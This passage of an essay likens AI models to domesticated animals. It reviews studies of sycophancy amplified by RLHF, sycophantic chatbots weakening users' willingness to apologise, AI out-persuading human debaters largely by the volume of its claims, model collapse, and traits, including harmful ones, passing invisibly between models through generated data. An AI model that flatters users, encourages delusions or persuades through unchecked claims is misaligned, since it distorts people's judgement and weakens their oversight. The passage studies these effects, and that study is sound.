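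Critics reply that a model can understand a value without having it, just as a good fraudster understands what his victims hope for. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a ransom note as fluently as a sermon. Defenders accept this, and say that the later stages of training determine which concepts guide the model's behavior. They also admit that making this work in every kind of situation is much harder than making it work in one, and that a common failure is a model encouraging a user's delusion because its training also taught it to keep users happy.

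Human concepts therefore give developers a better target than breeders had, but developers can still reward the wrong thing. An AI that understands people may also look after them better, as a shepherd who understands sheep may, but it has just as much discretion over how to treat them.

### Learning from approval

Keepers have always known some of their animals' weaknesses. Farmers learned from watching sheep that they will follow an animal that walks ahead of them, and slaughterhouses used to keep a trained goat, called a Judas goat, to lead sheep up the ramp. A language model learns about human weaknesses from text people have written, including advertisements, love letters and guides to selling insurance. Developers then adjust the model according to which answers people like.

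Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this last step makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings.) Suppose that a user makes a false claim. Let *g* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the claim and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *r* be the answer's reward. Training changes the share of answers that agree by

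Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) before training. This is the Price equation again, with answers in place of puppies. Agreement spreads if the answers that agree tend to earn higher rewards, just as biting spreads if biters leave more pups.

In the simplest case, every answer that agrees earns *d* more than every answer that doesn't. If the model agreed a share *p* of the time before training, it will afterwards agree a share

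*p* exp(β*d*) / [1 − *p* + *p* exp(β*d*)]

of the time. With *p* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.2, gentle training (β = 1) raises the share from 30 to 34 per cent, but hard training (β = 10) raises it to 76 per cent. A slight preference for agreement among the raters can therefore become a strong one in the model. The effect nearly vanishes where the model was already sure of the right answer, because there is almost no agreement to amplify.

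Whether raters prefer agreement is less clear than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more, or less, than the rejected answer.

| Collection | Who rated the answers | More agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
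| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining cases the two answers were equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simple claim that people teach models to flatter them. But when users of Chatbot Arena made mistaken claims about morals or their dealings with other people, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Which raters a developer chooses and what it asks them seem to matter a good deal. The researchers did this work at Meta, which makes chatbots. They used an AI model to grade the answers, but the overall pattern was the same when they used two other models.

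They also found that models flatter people more when given information about them. Across 14 models, putting a matching description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation revealing a person's character also raised it, even when that person wasn't the user, so the models weren't simply tailoring their answers to the user. The finding is still a bad sign for assistants that remember their users, even though many people find that memory useful.

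### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how AI models flatter people about their conduct rather than their factual claims. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other readers had judged that the writer was. On average, the 11 models tested sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

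The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that the same advice came from a human. This made people trust the advice more, but it didn't significantly change the effect of sycophancy on their judgement.

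The experiments are too limited to support the word "dependence" in the title. After one conversation, people said they would return, but nobody checked whether they did, and wanting to return to something doesn't mean depending on it. The experiments also compared flattery with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism.

In a later three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users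 of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

These effects are small, and the people in the study didn't spend any less time with others, though they came to value their alternatives slightly less. Three weeks is too short to extrapolate to a lifetime, but the result does show how someone could lose an alternative without anybody taking it away. For example, if a person stops confiding in friends, the friends may eventually stop asking.

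People can resist sycophancy, however. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, about 55 per cent preferred the sycophantic one. The rest chose a chatbot that didn't automatically take their side, and those who chose the challenging one often said it gave the most objective advice.

### How persuasive AI is

Flattery mostly leaves people's opinions unchanged. A keeper that could change their opinions would be more worrying, because human control over AI depends on people judging it for themselves.

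*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further AI moved them.

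| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they helped choose the topics. They had good reason to do well, since the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

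AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it wrote. It answered almost at once with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were wrong.

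This weakens the argument that AI exploits a deep knowledge of human weakness, because the AI in these conversations did well largely by giving more reasons than a person could type. But it doesn't refute the argument, since the slower AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world and presumably learned how to argue from human writing.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

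Most of this wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a trusted friend in the same room might be much more persuasive than a debater typing. But someone who depends on AI talks to it every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

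### How dogs influence their owners

For now, AI is in one respect more like the pet than the owner, because people decide which models to keep and are more likely to keep those that please them. People have selected dogs in a similar way for many thousands of years, and some biologists think this selection changed dogs' faces.

Dogs have a small muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, which makes their eyes look bigger and gives them an expression like that of a sad person. For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019), Kaminski, Waller and colleagues dissected six dogs and four wolves. The muscle was well developed in the dogs but little more than a few fibres in the wolves. The team also filmed 27 dogs and nine wolves facing a stranger for about two minutes each. The dogs raised their eyebrows more often, and only dogs made the strongest movements. An earlier study had found that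 shelter dogs found homes sooner if they made this movement more. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that people had favoured such dogs, perhaps without realising it, and that the muscle evolved as a result.

Later dissections have undermined this explanation. The 2024 study *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too* found a well-developed eyebrow muscle in every coyote examined. *Beyond Domestication* (de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) found it in all 12 animals dissected from four wild South American species, whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs 9 or 10 million years ago. Dogs therefore probably inherited the muscle, and wolves may have lost most of theirs. The 2026 study also cites research in which 94 per cent of dogs' eyebrow raises accompanied an eye movement, which suggests that a dog may often just be looking at something. People could still have favoured dogs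 that used this inherited muscle appealingly, but its presence is poor evidence that they did.

Research on gazing is less contested but still open to doubt. In a 2015 experiment, Miho Nagasawa and colleagues measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants, before and after dogs and their owners spent half an hour together. Long mutual gazes went with a rise in oxytocin in both dog and owner, but not when people interacted with wolves. A follow-up, *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner* (Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues, 2017), reported that dogs of old Japanese breeds gazed more at their owners after being given oxytocin. But the dogs were in a room with two strangers, and Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) asked whether the hormone reflected stress rather than pleasure. *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*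 (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019) noted that it was unclear whether the rise depended on the bond with an owner or could happen between any dog and any person.

Dogs clearly influence their owners, whatever the biological basis of that influence. Vets see many overweight dogs, partly because owners find it hard to refuse a dog that stares at them during dinner. The dog doesn't need to intend this influence, and the extra food isn't good for it. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters people because they reward flattery can influence them without intending to or benefiting from it.

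A dog that begs is still a pet because its owner controls the food and can refuse. The dog also begs from only one household at a time, whereas a developer can adjust a model using ratings from thousands of people and then release it to millions. If those people need the model and have few alternatives, they will find it harder to refuse than the dog's owner does.

### Whether AI goes on needing human data

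A dog still depends on its owner, no matter how appealing it is. If AI developers always needed new human writing, people could bargain with that writing as well as with the repairs and electricity that AI needs from them.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate if each one learns from text written by the one before, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. In one example, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation.

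When AI models learn from text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, and each model learns from 10,000 words written by its predecessor. The chance that the word is missing from that sample is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. A model trained without the word will hardly ever use it, so the next model's sample probably won't contain it either. A word ten times as common has only about a one in 22,000 chance of disappearing at each step. Small closed flocks lose rare gene variants in the same way, which is one reason shepherds borrow rams from other flocks.

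Models trained on earlier models' output deteriorated only slightly when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original human text in each round of training. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that experiments in which each model learns only from the last one's output are unrealistic, because in practice new text is added to the old rather than replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows with every generation if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. Adding up the batches gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds about 1.64, so the error never rises above about 1.64 times its starting level.

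Synthetic training data, meaning data made by a model, can still do some damage even if that damage is limited. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that in some theoretical settings, adding more training data may eventually stop improving the model if even 1 per cent of the data is synthetic.

Developers now deliberately make synthetic data and select it carefully. Microsoft's phi-4, a fairly small model released in December 2024, learned largely from synthetic text. It beat GPT-4o, the model it had mainly learned from, on some science and mathematics tests. Its developers still based much of the synthetic text on passages from books, websites and code written by people.

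Models can also learn from answers that a computer checks. The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 that learned the board game go only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar method with a language model, rewarding it mainly for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent without any human examples of how to reason. However, it had first learned language from an enormous amount of human text.

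This method works best when a program can check whether an answer is right, but no program can check whether a condolence letter is kind. Developers can ask another model to judge the letter, though that model learned what counts as kind from people and may apply the standard badly. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges de-emphasised those values. They chose values likely to cause trouble, so the result is evidence that the problem can arise but doesn't measure how common it is.

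AI still seems to need human data, especially about what people want, but it needs less for each new skill that a computer can check. This need gives people limited protection, because developers already have copies of most of what people have published, and a writer can't withdraw a book from a model that has learned from it. Authors have some power through the courts. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and the settlement gave authors no general right to refuse such training.

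If models needed less human data, the reassuring argument would also be weaker. The more a model learns from automatic checks instead of people, the less reason there is to expect its thinking to follow human concepts. For instance, the reasoning of DeepSeek's model began to mix languages and became hard to read, so the company used readable examples to correct this in the version it released for general use.

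### When human data comes partly from AI

New human data also increasingly reflects AI, and some of it is AI output. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues hired workers on an online platform to summarise medical research and estimated that between a third and nearly half of them had used a language model. The study was small, but it suggests that anyone who pays online workers for human judgement may get AI output instead.

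Even people who aren't using AI may sound more like it. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development transcribed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They identified words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and found that speakers began using them noticeably more often after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

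Some of the speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, although this is less likely in casual podcasts. Words also come into fashion for other reasons. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing the words with others that had previously followed similar trends, but such a comparison can't fully rule out other causes. Saying "delve" is harmless, and the study matters mainly because a habit that probably arose in training seems to have spread to ordinary speech. Other habits could spread the same way.

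Some of what people pick up from AI might be good. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied decades of professional go games and found that players made better and more original moves after programs began to beat them. But go players can tell fairly soon whether a new move works. Someone who has picked up an opinion or a way of consoling a friend from a chatbot gets much less feedback.

AI-made data may also carry traits that no reader can see in it. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, which mentioned no animals, and it named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. More harmful traits passed between models in the same way. The transfer worked only when both models came from the same or a closely related starting model, so it is most likely to happen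 within a lineage.

Developers treat human ratings as an independent check on a model. If the raters have spent years talking to earlier models, their ratings partly reflect what those models led them to like, which makes it harder to learn what people want. Satisfaction could then keep rising while the models got no better at serving the wishes people started with, as in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation of the adviser.

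Seed banks keep old varieties of wheat in case modern ones lose something that farmers turn out to need. Archives of writing from before 2022 could do the same for language, and developers would be foolish to lose them. But the archives don't contain what people think about anything that has happened since. To learn that, developers would have to ask people who don't use AI much, and pay attention to their answers even when most customers disagreed.
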